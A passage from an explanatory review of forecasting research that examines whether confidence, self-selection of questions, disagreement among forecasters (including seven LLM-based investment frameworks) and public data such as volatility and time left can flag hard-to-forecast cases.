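| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Some rows don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) Training mainly lowered people's confidence, and teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The benefit of training lasted the whole forecasting year, but forecasters with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. These improvements are in the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An untrained forecaster working alone could close that gap by taking 4 points off every forecast, without learning anything about which ones were wrong.

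Hit rates at each level of confidence give better evidence on whether people can rank their forecasts by how likely they are to be right. Forecasts made with more confidence came true more often, at close to the stated rates, and this also held for individual forecasters across different questions. Confidence and accuracy both rose as a question's closing date approached, which could have produced the pattern by itself, but Moore and colleagues found much the same relationship when they analyzed each fifth of a question's life separately.

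Some of this ranking takes little insight. Some questions had two possible outcomes and others up to five, and anyone would be less sure of picking the right one out of five. A forecaster who knew only how often each kind of event happens would also be right more often when more confident. Moore and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of confidence rather than improvement on a baseline, so a baseline may also have got the confident forecasts in their data right.

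Among the most confident forecasts, higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy. People said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and in those cases they were right 84% of the time. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. The extreme forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened.

Asking people about their expertise was much less useful than asking for a probability. The forecasters rated their expertise from 1 to 5 on every question they answered, and these ratings had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. Moore and colleagues changed the wording each year, even asking in the third year how confident people were in the forecast itself, but the results were about the same. In the second year, people rated which fifth they belonged to in expertise among those answering the question. The average should have been 3 but was 2.44, so they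 underrated themselves against others while slightly overrating their chances of being right. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell when they know more about a question than they did last month, but find it harder to compare their knowledge with other people's. If so, forecasters may have trouble identifying the questions on which they are better than their rivals, even when they know which questions are risky.

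### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard–easy effect. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on hard questions and 90% of the time on easy ones, but reports 70% confidence on the hard ones and 80% on the easy ones. This person is 10 points overconfident on the hard questions and 10 points underconfident on the easy ones, but is still more confident on the easy ones. The hard–easy effect is therefore weak evidence that people can't tell hard questions from easy ones. It may only mean that their confidence varies less than it should.

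The effect may also be partly a statistical artifact. Moore and colleagues, citing a 1994 paper by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, point out that hard questions leave more room for overconfidence. On a yes-or-no question, nobody's confidence in their preferred answer can be below 50%. People who are guessing because the questions are so hard will be right half the time, so any random error in their stated confidence can only make them overconfident. Random error has the opposite effect when the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right.

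Sorting questions by their results also distorts measures of calibration. A forecaster who says 70% on ten questions and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated. But a researcher who labels the three misses "hard" and the seven hits "easy" will find 70 points of overconfidence on the hard questions and 30 points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

Mandel and Barnes avoided the most direct form of this problem in their 2014 study of Canadian intelligence forecasts by using experts' retrospective ratings of difficulty rather than the analysts' errors. Barnes, who had directed the analysts' division, reviewed the ratings, and the raters settled disagreements by discussion.

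The analysts were underconfident overall. If events they called 75% likely happened 85% of the time, they would be underconfident by 10 points. Median underconfidence was 4.4 points on the easier forecasts and 10.6 on the harder ones, the opposite of the hard–easy effect. The analysts also discriminated somewhat less well on the harder forecasts, so they seem to have recognized that these were harder and lowered their confidence more than necessary.

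Hindsight probably doesn't explain this reversal. Raters who knew the outcomes might have labelled the analysts' mistakes as hard cases, which would have made the analysts look overconfident on hard forecasts, as in the example above. The result on confidence is therefore more trustworthy than the result on discrimination, which hindsight could have exaggerated.

Mandel and Barnes attribute the underconfidence to caution. Intelligence analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers, and overstating a case can hurt them more than understating it. In support of this, the analysts were also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Their median underconfidence was 7.1 points on these and 4.4 on less important ones. Importance and difficulty had separate effects, but together they accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.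 The study had no comparison group of analysts free from such pressure, so caution is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on these forecasts.

The analysts' accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Apart from the 50–50 calls, 94% of their forecasts pointed in the right direction, and Mandel observes in the magazine Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. This helps explain why the analysts were underconfident in general, but if it were the only reason, they would have been less underconfident on the harder forecasts, where they had more room to be wrong.

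Mandel and Barnes also tried to correct the analysts' forecasts afterwards, using the formula

t = f^a / [f^a + (1 − f)^a],

where f is the original probability and t is the corrected one. Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%. With a set to 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the value of a using the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The correction also leaves the forecasts in the same order of confidence, so it improves calibration without making it any easier to tell which forecasts will be wrong.

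### Do more confident economists make smaller errors?

Economic forecasters sometimes state their uncertainty directly. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, respondents give a single figure for growth or inflation and also assign a probability to each of several ranges. Someone who puts nearly all the probability in one range is more confident than someone who spreads it over five. Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty- Ex Ante and Ex Post*, compared the width of these distributions with the errors in respondents' forecasts.

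An earlier version of the paper, *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (2012), covers surveys from 1981 to 2010, with forecasts of annual growth and inflation made one to eight quarters ahead. Clements found little evidence at any horizon that the forecasters who stated more uncertainty made larger errors. For inflation at the longer horizons, there was a hint that the less confident forecasters did better. Because people had joined and left the survey at different times, Clements also adjusted for how hard each period had been for everyone, but this did not reveal a link between greater stated uncertainty and larger errors.

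Clements compared different people with each other, so the results don't rule out that people can tell which of their own forecasts are less reliable. A cautious forecaster may generally give wider ranges than a bold one, even if both widen their ranges at the right times. Some people had also made as few as eight forecasts at each horizon, which would make a modest link between confidence and accuracy hard to detect. But the results are still a good reason not to choose an economist for sounding sure.

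The forecasters tended to be overconfident when predicting more than a year ahead, especially about growth, but were underconfident within the year. With one quarter left, ranges that should have contained the inflation rate half the time contained it 90% of the time.

Forecasters could have worked out that their errors would shrink as more quarters became known. Annual growth, which compares one year's average output with the previous year's, is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates. The weights are ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, with the largest on the first quarter of the year being forecast. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the quarters still unknown. Eight quarters ahead, all seven are unknown and this square root is √2.75, or about 1.66. In the final quarter,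 only the last weight remains and it is 0.25, so the typical error is about 15% as large.

The actual errors roughly followed this pattern. By the final quarter, the average forecast's errors had fallen to 18% of their size at the eight-quarter horizon for growth and 25% for inflation. The forecasters' stated uncertainty fell much less, and for inflation it ended up about two and a half times as large as the errors. Clements suggests that the forecasters may not have realized how much of the year's result is already settled once the early quarters are known.

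Forecasters also failed to signal that the financial crisis would be unusually hard to forecast. Including the crisis sharply raised the errors in growth forecasts at the longer horizons, but it hardly changed the average uncertainty that forecasters stated. The time left until the end of the year was a better guide to the size of their errors than their stated uncertainty.

### Letting people choose their questions

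People can also show what they think they know by choosing which questions to answer. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020), a dissertation based partly on work with Steyvers and other colleagues, describes several experiments on whether such choices make a group more accurate. The first experiments used general knowledge questions, such as whether Asia or North America is the larger continent, so they tested whether people could tell what they knew rather than whether they could forecast.

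In the first experiment, 83 people worked on an easier set of 100 questions and another 83 on a harder set. They saw the questions in blocks of 20 and rated the difficulty of each question. In each block, some people then chose five questions to answer, and the others had to answer five picked at random. The crowd's answer to a question was the majority's answer, and a question that nobody answered counted as half right.

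On the easier set, the crowd was right on 82.5% of the questions when people chose their questions and 73.0% when they didn't. On the harder set, the figures were 58.5% and 46.0%. A majority vote is a crude measure with only 100 questions, so Bennett and colleagues also calculated the share of people who answered each question correctly and averaged it over the questions. On the easier set, this average was 79.1% with choice and 67.4% without, which is much stronger evidence of a gain.

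Choosing their own questions helped individuals partly because they could avoid ones that everyone found hard. On the easier set, people who chose their questions got 86.1% of their answers right, compared with 67.3% for those who couldn't choose. This gap of about 19 points narrows to about 12 when every question counts equally. Most of the advantage therefore remained on the same questions, so people must have had some idea of what they personally knew. They also tended to choose questions they had rated as easier than other people had.

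The benefit of choosing questions is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. A second experiment with new participants gave weaker results on the easier set. When people chose five questions per block, the majority was right on 76.0% of the questions, slightly below the 78.5% for people with no choice. A third group, who could answer as many questions as they liked, answered 44 on average, and their majority was right 82.0% of the time. On the finer measure, both groups with a choice (73.8% and 76.1%) did better than the group without one (68.6%), but the evidence was clear only for the third group.

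Bennett and Steyvers then looked for people who were especially good at recognizing their own ignorance. In *Leveraging metacognitive ability to improve crowd accuracy via impossible questions*, they mixed six questions that had no correct answer with 94 ordinary general knowledge questions. One was whether the main symptom of "Seradot's disease", which doesn't exist, is a fever or a rash. People could skip any question, and skipping was the only way to avoid being wrong on these six.

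The 35 participants skipped 8% of the ordinary questions and 43% of the impossible ones, so they still answered more than half of the questions that nobody could answer. People who skipped more of the impossible questions were more accurate on the ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.58 when Bennett and Steyvers repeated the experiment with 32 people, and 0.33 in an earlier study of 92 students that they reanalysed. People who skipped more impossible questions also skipped more ordinary ones, so they may have been more accurate partly because they left out answers they would have got wrong.

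Seven of the 35 participants skipped all six impossible questions. On average, these seven answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the whole group. Bennett and Steyvers write that selecting people this way outperforms selecting them by past accuracy, but their evidence is uneven. They compared it with 10,000 alternative selections, each keeping only the people who had correctly answered six randomly chosen ordinary questions. Selecting by impossible questions did better than about two thirds of these alternatives in the first experiment and about 98% in the second, where only two people had skipped all six impossible questions.

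These results may not carry over to forecasting. Some people already know the answer to a quiz question, so feeling sure of an answer is often a sign that it is right. But someone can know a lot about a country's politics and still be unable to tell who will win its next election.

Bennett examined real forecasts in a competition that IARPA ran from 2017 to early 2020, in which teams combined human and machine forecasts of world events. Bennett's team had about 600 online workers each week. For the first seven weeks of the phase that Bennett analysed, they could choose from all the open questions, and 54% of their forecasts went to a quarter of the questions. Some other questions had only five forecasters after a week. The extra forecasts on popular questions added little. In a simulation on the 18 questions that had resolved by then, Bennett discarded about half of the forecasts by allowing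 no more than 75 per question, and the average score worsened only from 0.378 to 0.381. (On this scale, a constant 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

From the eighth week, workers who wanted a new question had to choose from the ten with the fewest forecasters. Under free choice, the team's combined human forecasts had scored 0.389 (lower is better), and those of a separate group run by IARPA had scored 0.349. After the change, the team scored 0.319 and IARPA's group 0.345. Restricting choice may have helped, but the statistical evidence supported an effect and no effect almost equally. The change also applied to the whole team at once, so anything else that changed around that time could have affected the result. Bennett had already suspected that the quiz results might not apply here, because workers could research a question after choosing it, so their initial knowledge would matter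 less.

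## Does disagreement among forecasters identify hard cases?

Comparing several forecasts of the same event gives a difficulty score without asking anyone to judge their own reliability. If economists' growth forecasts all fall between 1.8% and 2.2% one year and range from −1% to 4% the next, it seems sensible to trust the second set less. Most economic surveys ask each forecaster for only a single figure, so economists have often used the spread of the answers as a stand-in for uncertainty. Similarly, weather services compare runs of a model from slightly different starting conditions, and researchers compare a language model's answers to the same question asked several times.

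### What disagreement leaves out

Disagreement is only one part of a group's uncertainty. Suppose n forecasters each give a probability distribution for next year's growth, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². A pooled forecast averages these distributions, and its mean is μ̄. Under forecaster i's distribution, the expected squared distance of growth from μ̄ is σ_i² + (μ_i − μ̄)². Averaging over the forecasters gives the variance of the pool:

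pooled variance = (1/n) Σ σ_i² + (1/n) Σ (μ_i − μ̄)².

The first term is the average individual variance, and the second is the disagreement.

Suppose two economists forecast growth of 1% and 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The average individual variance is 1 and the disagreement, measured as the variance between their forecasts, is 1, so the pooled variance is 2. The next year both forecast 2%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The disagreement falls to zero, but the pooled variance rises to 4. The second year would look easier to forecast judging by disagreement alone, even though both economists are less sure about it.

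The identity also holds for yes-or-no questions, where a forecast of p has a variance of p(1 − p). If one forecaster says 30% and another says 70%, the average individual variance is 0.21, the disagreement is 0.04, and the pooled variance is 0.25. If both say 50%, the pooled variance is again 0.25, but the disagreement is zero. Well-informed people all give a fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads, even though it has the highest irreducible error of any yes-or-no event.

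This identity concerns the uncertainty that forecasters state. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, made a related argument about the errors themselves. They split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of the forecaster's own. If the two are independent, with variances σ_λ² and σ_ε², a typical forecaster's expected squared error is

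σ_λ² + σ_ε².

The shared part of the forecast error comes from shocks that nobody foresaw, such as a sudden rise in oil prices. Such a shock changes every forecast's error by the same amount, so the spread of the forecasts does not help predict it. Disagreement reflects only σ_ε², the variance of the part of the error specific to each forecaster.

The omission is worse for the average forecast, which is what most people use. Averaging n forecasts reduces the individual part to σ_ε²/n but does not reduce the shared part. With 40 forecasters, a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 1, the average forecast has an expected squared error of 4.025. If the individual variance rises to 4, disagreement quadruples, but this expected squared error rises only to 4.1.

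Disagreement can still be a fair guide to a typical forecaster's uncertainty if shared shocks are small or always about the same size. Lahiri and Sheng therefore expected it to work better at short horizons and in stable periods. More shocks can arrive before a distant deadline, and shocks are larger in unstable periods.

Professional forecasters shared a large error about euro-area inflation after the pandemic. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that the average inflation forecast in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey peaked at 5.1% in 2021–23, while inflation itself peaked at 10.6%. Outside the final survey of 2022, only 17 individual forecasts had a mean above 5%. Even the highest forecasts were mostly far too low, so disagreement among forecasters was a poor measure of how wrong they could all be.

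### Agreement based on old information

Forecasters can also agree because they all lack recent information. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, call this "stale consensus". In their model, forecasters follow a quantity that tends to return to a long-run average, x̄. They all use the same method, but each last saw the true value at a different time. Someone whose information is a periods old forecasts

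x̄ + ρ^a (X_old − x̄),

where X_old is the value they last saw and ρ, between 0 and 1 in the simplest case, is how much of a departure from the average survives each period. As a grows, ρ^a shrinks towards zero, and the forecast moves towards the long-run average whatever the forecaster last saw.

Let S² be the quantity's long-run variance. The variance of the forecaster's error is then S²(1 − ρ^(2a)), which rises towards S² as the information ages. If one forecaster's information is m periods old and another's is g periods older still, their expected squared disagreement is

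S² ρ^(2m) (1 − ρ^(2g)),

which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The table sets ρ to 0.85, the value in the paper's own simulation, and S² to 1. One forecaster's information is always one period older than the other's.

| Age of the two forecasters' information | Error variance, fresher | Error variance, staler | Expected squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 periods | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
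| 3 and 4 periods | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 11 periods | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The forecasters agree most closely when they know the least. In each row, apart from rounding, the disagreement equals the difference between the two error variances. Shrestha and colleagues prove that this equality holds for a much wider class of processes, as long as both forecasters make the best use of what they last saw. Disagreement then measures how much the worse-informed forecaster could reduce their error variance by learning what the other knows, but not how much error would remain.

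Disagreement disappears only if the quantity tends to return to an average. If it follows a random walk, in which each change starts from wherever the last one ended, forecasters repeat the last value they saw. Their expected disagreement then depends only on how much older one forecaster's information is than another's, however old both are. Agreement based on stale information is therefore a more plausible danger for unemployment or inflation than for share prices, which behave much more like a random walk.

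### Evidence from economic surveys

The ECB survey allows a direct comparison of disagreement and stated uncertainty because it asks each forecaster for both a single figure and a probability distribution. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) used one-year-ahead forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2017, with an average of just over 40 respondents per survey. Earlier studies had compared group averages, which might hide a relationship between disagreement and uncertainty, so Rich and Tracy measured both for each forecaster. Disagreement was the average distance between a forecaster's figure and everyone else's, and uncertainty was the width of the middle half of the forecaster's distribution.

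Disagreement explained only 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty for growth, 0.5% for inflation and 0.1% for unemployment. A second measure, which compared forecasters' whole distributions rather than their single figures, explained 5% to 10%. That fell to between 0.5% and 2.6% after Rich and Tracy allowed for differences between surveys and between forecasters.

Uncertainty and disagreement seem to have different causes. Between 39% and 48% of the variation in uncertainty came from lasting differences between people, as some forecasters habitually give wide ranges and others narrow ones. Disagreement depended much more on the date, and it jumped during the global financial crisis. Rich and Tracy also looked separately at the years before 2008 and after 2009 to see whether disagreement tracks uncertainty more closely in calm periods, as Lahiri and Sheng's argument implies. The relationship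 was weak in both periods, with no clear difference between them.

Very large changes in disagreement may still signal changes in uncertainty. Rich and Tracy cite work by Boero, Smith and Wallis on a Bank of England survey, in which disagreement and uncertainty rose together at the start of the financial crisis. Boero, Smith and Wallis concluded that disagreement is a useful stand-in for uncertainty when it changes a lot, but that its smaller changes mean little.

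It is better to test whether disagreement predicts forecast errors than whether it tracks stated uncertainty, which may itself be a poor guide to error. Clements found little sign in the US survey that less confident forecasters made larger errors. Vansteenberghe found that the distance between the average forecast and the ECB's 2% target explains about 70% of the variation in average stated inflation uncertainty.

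An earlier paper, *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017), compared forecasters' distance from their colleagues with the size of their errors in the ECB surveys from 1999 to 2014. Forecasters who were further from their colleagues made larger errors. A forecaster who was one percentage point further away on average had an error about 0.4 points larger for growth, 0.7 for inflation and 0.6 for unemployment. But disagreement explained only 0.3% to 2.7% of the variation in the size of errors. Most of the variation came from the date of the survey, because some periods were hard for everyone.

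This comparison was between forecasters in the same survey, so it helps show which forecasters to trust less rather than which periods will be hard to forecast. The date mattered most, but Rich and Tracy could estimate its effect only after the outcomes were known.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested whether disagreement identifies hard periods, using forecasts of nominal US gross domestic product from about 200 quarterly surveys at each of three horizons. The rank correlation between the spread of a survey's forecasts and the error of their average was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. More disagreement went with larger errors, but only weakly, and least at the longest horizon, as one would expect from Lahiri and Sheng's argument.

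Reia and Fontanari kept the horizons separate because some of the correlation would otherwise have come from the horizon, which is known without looking at the forecasts. The current-quarter forecasts were on average about three times as accurate as the four-quarter forecasts and about a quarter as spread out.

They also simulated a group of ideal forecasters for each survey. These forecasts had the same spread as the real economists', but their errors were independent and averaged zero, so the group had no shared error. In the simulations, the correlation between spread and error was 0.39, 0.37 and 0.44 at the three horizons, without the decline seen in the real data. The ideal group's average forecast was about ten times as accurate as the economists', which suggests that most of the real group's error was shared.

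Even for the ideal forecasters, the correlation was far below 1. A wide spread means a large error is more likely, but the average can still be close to the truth by chance. So a modest correlation with actual errors doesn't by itself show that a difficulty score is bad.

### Does diversity make a crowd more accurate?

Reia and Fontanari's result may seem to contradict the diversity prediction theorem, which some people take to mean that more varied forecasts make a crowd more accurate. The theorem is an identity:

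crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

Here diversity is the variance of the individual forecasts, and the crowd's forecast is their mean. If two economists forecast growth of 1% and 3% and it turns out to be 4%, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The diversity is 1. The crowd's forecast is 2%, so its squared error is 4, which equals the average squared error minus the diversity (5 − 1).

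More diversity would reduce the crowd's error if the average individual error stayed the same, but the two usually change together. If the forecasts were instead 1.9% and 2.1%, and growth was 2.2%, the average individual squared error would be 0.05, the diversity 0.01, and the crowd's squared error 0.04. All three are a hundred times smaller than in the first example. The theorem holds in both examples, and the one with more disagreement has the larger crowd error.

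The theorem compares a crowd with its members on a single question, but a difficulty score has to compare different questions. On harder questions, individual errors tend to grow along with the diversity of forecasts, usually by enough to make the crowd less accurate too.

### Seven AI advisers and a no-change forecast

These survey results don't show whether disagreement identifies the cases where forecasters do better or worse than a simple baseline. Ramdowar (2026) tested this in *When AI Advisors Agree*, using forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform. Ramdowar has a commercial interest in iPulse AI as founder of the company that develops it, although the results don't make the platform look especially good.

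The platform produces forecasts from seven investment "frameworks", with labels such as Ray Dalio, Niccolò Machiavelli and Sherlock Holmes. Each has a different emphasis. The Machiavelli framework, for example, focuses on incentives and control, and another focuses on accounting risks. All seven ran on versions of Google's Gemini models. Ramdowar averaged their forecasts of each asset's price change over roughly the next three months and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the seven forecasts.

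The study covers 232 assets, mostly company shares, in four batches of forecasts issued between April and July 2026, which gives 928 outcomes. The average absolute error across all outcomes was 15.15 percentage points for the seven frameworks together and 14.99 for a baseline forecast of no change in price, so there was no evidence that the frameworks improved on the baseline overall.

Ramdowar then sorted the forecasts in each batch into quarters by disagreement. The last column shows past volatility, calculated from each asset's previous 60 daily price changes and scaled to the length of the forecast.

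| Disagreement | Frameworks' error | No-change error | Past volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The frameworks disagreed most about assets whose prices were about to move a lot, which made every forecast worse. Their error doubled from the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but the error of the baseline, which forecasts no change, rose by slightly more. The gap between the two errors changed by only −0.52 points (95% interval −1.74 to 0.69), so disagreement did not clearly show where the frameworks would do worse relative to the baseline.

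Much of this information was already in the price history. Assets with more volatile prices produced more disagreement, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.69 in the four batches. In every batch, past volatility was more closely related to the frameworks' error than disagreement was. When Ramdowar compared assets of similar volatility, the ones with more disagreement did not have clearly larger errors.

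Volatility was also better than disagreement for choosing which forecasts to keep. Keeping the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, and keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility reduced it to 7.97. But the no-change forecast had an error of 8.00 on those low-volatility assets, so choosing them did not reveal any forecasting skill.

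Excluding the first batch shrinks volatility's advantage over disagreement from 2.34 points to 0.02. The comparison with the baseline is less fragile, because none of Ramdowar's alternative analyses showed a clear relationship between disagreement and the frameworks' advantage over the baseline.

Dividing disagreement by volatility, to show whether forecasters disagreed more than usual for an asset that volatile, made the selection worse. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratios had an average error of 18.45 points, higher than the average for all forecasts. Volatile assets often had low ratios because their disagreement was divided by a large number, even though their prices were hard to forecast.

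Agreement about direction was no more reliable as a signal. When at least six of the seven frameworks agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same, their average forecast had the right direction 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when fewer agreed. But a majority vote was right 54.3% of the time in the cases with less agreement. The apparent benefit of agreement came from the average doing badly when it pointed the opposite way from the majority, as it can if, say, four frameworks expect small rises and three expect large falls.

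The study's other limits are good reasons not to generalize its exact numbers to other models or markets. The four forecast periods overlap, so one market-wide shock could affect several of them. Forecasts from one family of models given seven sets of instructions are less independent than forecasts from seven analysts, and may share more errors. Ramdowar included only assets with complete records in all four batches, chose the analyses after a first look at the data, and did not publish the full set of outcomes.

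### Testing a signal against a baseline

Ramdowar's comparison suggests a test for any difficulty score. For each case, let E be the forecaster's error and E₀ the baseline's error, and sort the cases by the score. If E rises with the score, the score identifies cases that are hard for this forecaster. To find out whether it also identifies where the forecaster is worth using, check whether the difference

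E − E₀

changes with the score too.

Suppose a difficulty score divides a set of questions into an easier half and a harder half, on which a forecaster's mean Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.20. If a baseline scores 0.06 and 0.21, the forecaster is better by 0.01 on both halves. The difficulty score has identified the harder questions, but it gives no reason to rely on the forecaster more in one half than the other. If the baseline instead scores 0.05 and 0.25, the forecaster matches it on the easier half and is better by 0.05 on the harder one. Abstaining on the harder half would cut the forecaster's mean score to 0.05, but it would discard the only half on which the forecaster improved on the baseline.

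A score that fails this test can still be useful. An investor deciding how much money to risk on an asset needs to know how far its price might move, even if no forecaster can beat a no-change forecast. For that purpose, the score should also be compared with signals that are easier to obtain, such as past volatility or the time left until the outcome. Collecting several forecasts to measure disagreement is worthwhile only if the disagreement adds information to these signals.

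The test also needs forecasts that differ enough from the baseline, because the errors of two forecasts of the same number can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves do. Half of the averaged forecasts in Ramdowar's study were within 3.16 points of no change, while actual price changes ranged from a fall of 52% to a rise of 206%. The frameworks' errors were therefore bound to be close to the baseline's in most cases, regardless of how much the frameworks disagreed. Forecasters who predicted larger changes would allow a better test of whether disagreement identifies where they do better than the baseline and where they do worse.

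## Can public data flag hard cases before anyone forecasts them?

Forecasters' confidence and disagreement can be measured only after they make forecasts, but an intelligence agency deciding where to assign analysts would want a difficulty score earlier. Past prices, records of violence and a question's closing date are known before anyone forecasts. Researchers can turn such data into a difficulty score with an error-prediction model, which is trained to predict how large another forecast's error will be.

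### Building an error-prediction model

Suppose an agency wants to know which of next year's questions its analysts will find hard. It could proceed in five steps.

1. Collect the analysts' past forecasts and compute the error of each one, for example its Brier score.
2. For every past question, record features as they stood on the day of the forecast, such as the time left until the question closes or how much the quantity in question has varied recently.
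3. Choose a cutoff date and train a model to predict the errors from the features, using only questions that had resolved by then.
4. Apply the model to questions that the analysts forecast after the cutoff, and rank them by predicted error.
5. When those questions resolve, check whether the ones with higher predicted errors really had larger errors.

The model would have to predict the difference between the analysts' error and the baseline's to find where the analysts improve on it, and that takes much more data. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, an analyst says 60% and the baseline says 50%. The analyst's score is 0.09 better than the baseline's if the event happens and 0.11 worse if it doesn't. On average the analyst scores 0.01 worse, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.10, so it would take about 400 such questions for the average difference to be two standard errors from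 zero.

### Mistakes that make errors look predictable

A feature leaks the outcome if it depends on something nobody could have known at the time of the forecast. Time to resolution is easy to get wrong. A question on whether a president will leave office before 2030 resolves early only if the president leaves, so anyone who knows that it resolved in 2027 also knows the answer. A model can therefore use the scheduled closing date, but not the actual resolution date. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, used actual dates to study about 90,000 forecasts from the websites Metaculus and PredictionBook. That is fine for describing the past, but an error-prediction model trained on these dates would have an unfair advantage. Revised statistics can also leak the outcome, for example if the model uses today's figure for growth in 2014 when forecasters at the time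 had only a first estimate.

Another mistake is to define difficulty by the errors under study. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compares 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. It defines the hard series as the 10% on which a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, had its largest errors. A neural network called NHITS had the lowest average error overall, but simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values, did best on the hard series.

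Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be more robust on difficult problems. But their definition of difficulty selects series that last year's seasonal pattern predicted badly, and simple exponential smoothing ignores seasons. On series with a clear seasonal pattern, it had the highest error of the ten methods they examined in detail. Its success on the hard series may therefore come partly from how they chose those series. Sorting the series by the seasonal naive forecast's error in an earlier year would avoid this problem and give a score available in advance.

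Hindsight can also affect the choice of features. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, notes that after the Taliban had taken over, many people called the fall of the Afghan government predictable, and describes such claims as "post-dictions". A researcher who looks at which forecasts failed and then picks features that set them apart does much the same thing. Researchers can avoid this by choosing features before seeing which forecasts failed, or by testing them on questions that played no part in the choice.

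### Time left, volatility and nearness to a threshold

Many forecasting questions ask whether some number will be above a threshold on a given date. If the number follows a random walk with a typical daily change of s, its typical change over T days is s√T. Let d be its current distance below the threshold. The chance that it ends above the threshold is then approximately

1 − Φ(z), where z = d / (s√T)

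and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a share that now costs $100.

| Threshold | Days left | Typical daily change | Chance of ending above | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 25 | $1 | 2.3% | 0.022 |
| $110 | 100 | $1 | 15.9% | 0.133 |
| $110 | 100 | $2 | 30.9% | 0.213 |
| $100 | any | any | 50% | 0.25 |

More time and more volatility make the question harder when the price is some way from the threshold, but make no difference when it is already there. An error-prediction model that includes time, volatility and distance from the threshold only as separate terms will not capture this.

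The same calculation also produces a baseline forecast. For the second question, it gives a probability of 15.9% as well as the irreducible error of 0.133. An expert is worth consulting only on questions where they know something that the price history does not contain, and these three features cannot identify those questions.

Real questions differ in more than these features, so time is a weaker signal than one might expect. In the Metaculus and PredictionBook data, forecasts of the same question were generally more accurate the closer they came to its resolution. But questions that took longer to resolve did not have worse forecasts. The correlation between a question's duration and its Brier score was −0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook, so longer questions scored very slightly better, if anything. This is probably because people ask different things about the distant future,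 often about matters that change slowly. The comparison is less reliable because it uses actual resolution dates, but it is still a good reason not to rank unrelated questions by time alone.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. With all forecasts pooled, the answer ranged from one day to 18 years, depending on the website and on the type of curve. The relationship between time and accuracy was too weak to support any single figure.

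Past volatility has a better record. In Ramdowar's study of share forecasts, it was more closely related to error than disagreement was, and in a large study of company sales, described below, it was one of the two best predictors of error.

### Length of record and type of event

Forecasters usually do better when they have more past data. Gordeev, Singer and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* by refitting simple models for each day of the pandemic's first months, using only what was known by that day. The models forecast total confirmed cases in up to 253 regions. Seven-day forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.7 in early March 2020 and by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.2 by June. Errors in 28-day forecasts were much larger but also fell steeply.

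The improvement came partly from the longer record and partly from the totals themselves becoming easier to forecast. A total of 100 cases is more likely to grow tenfold in a month than a total of 100,000. A baseline that assumed no new cases also improved over the same months, although a longer record could not have helped it.

Even after allowing for this, the number of cases so far was useful for predicting where errors would be large and where a standard epidemic model was worth using. In forecasts 28 days ahead, the model did worse than the no-change baseline in regions with very few cases, and was reliably better only once a region had passed about 1,000 cases.

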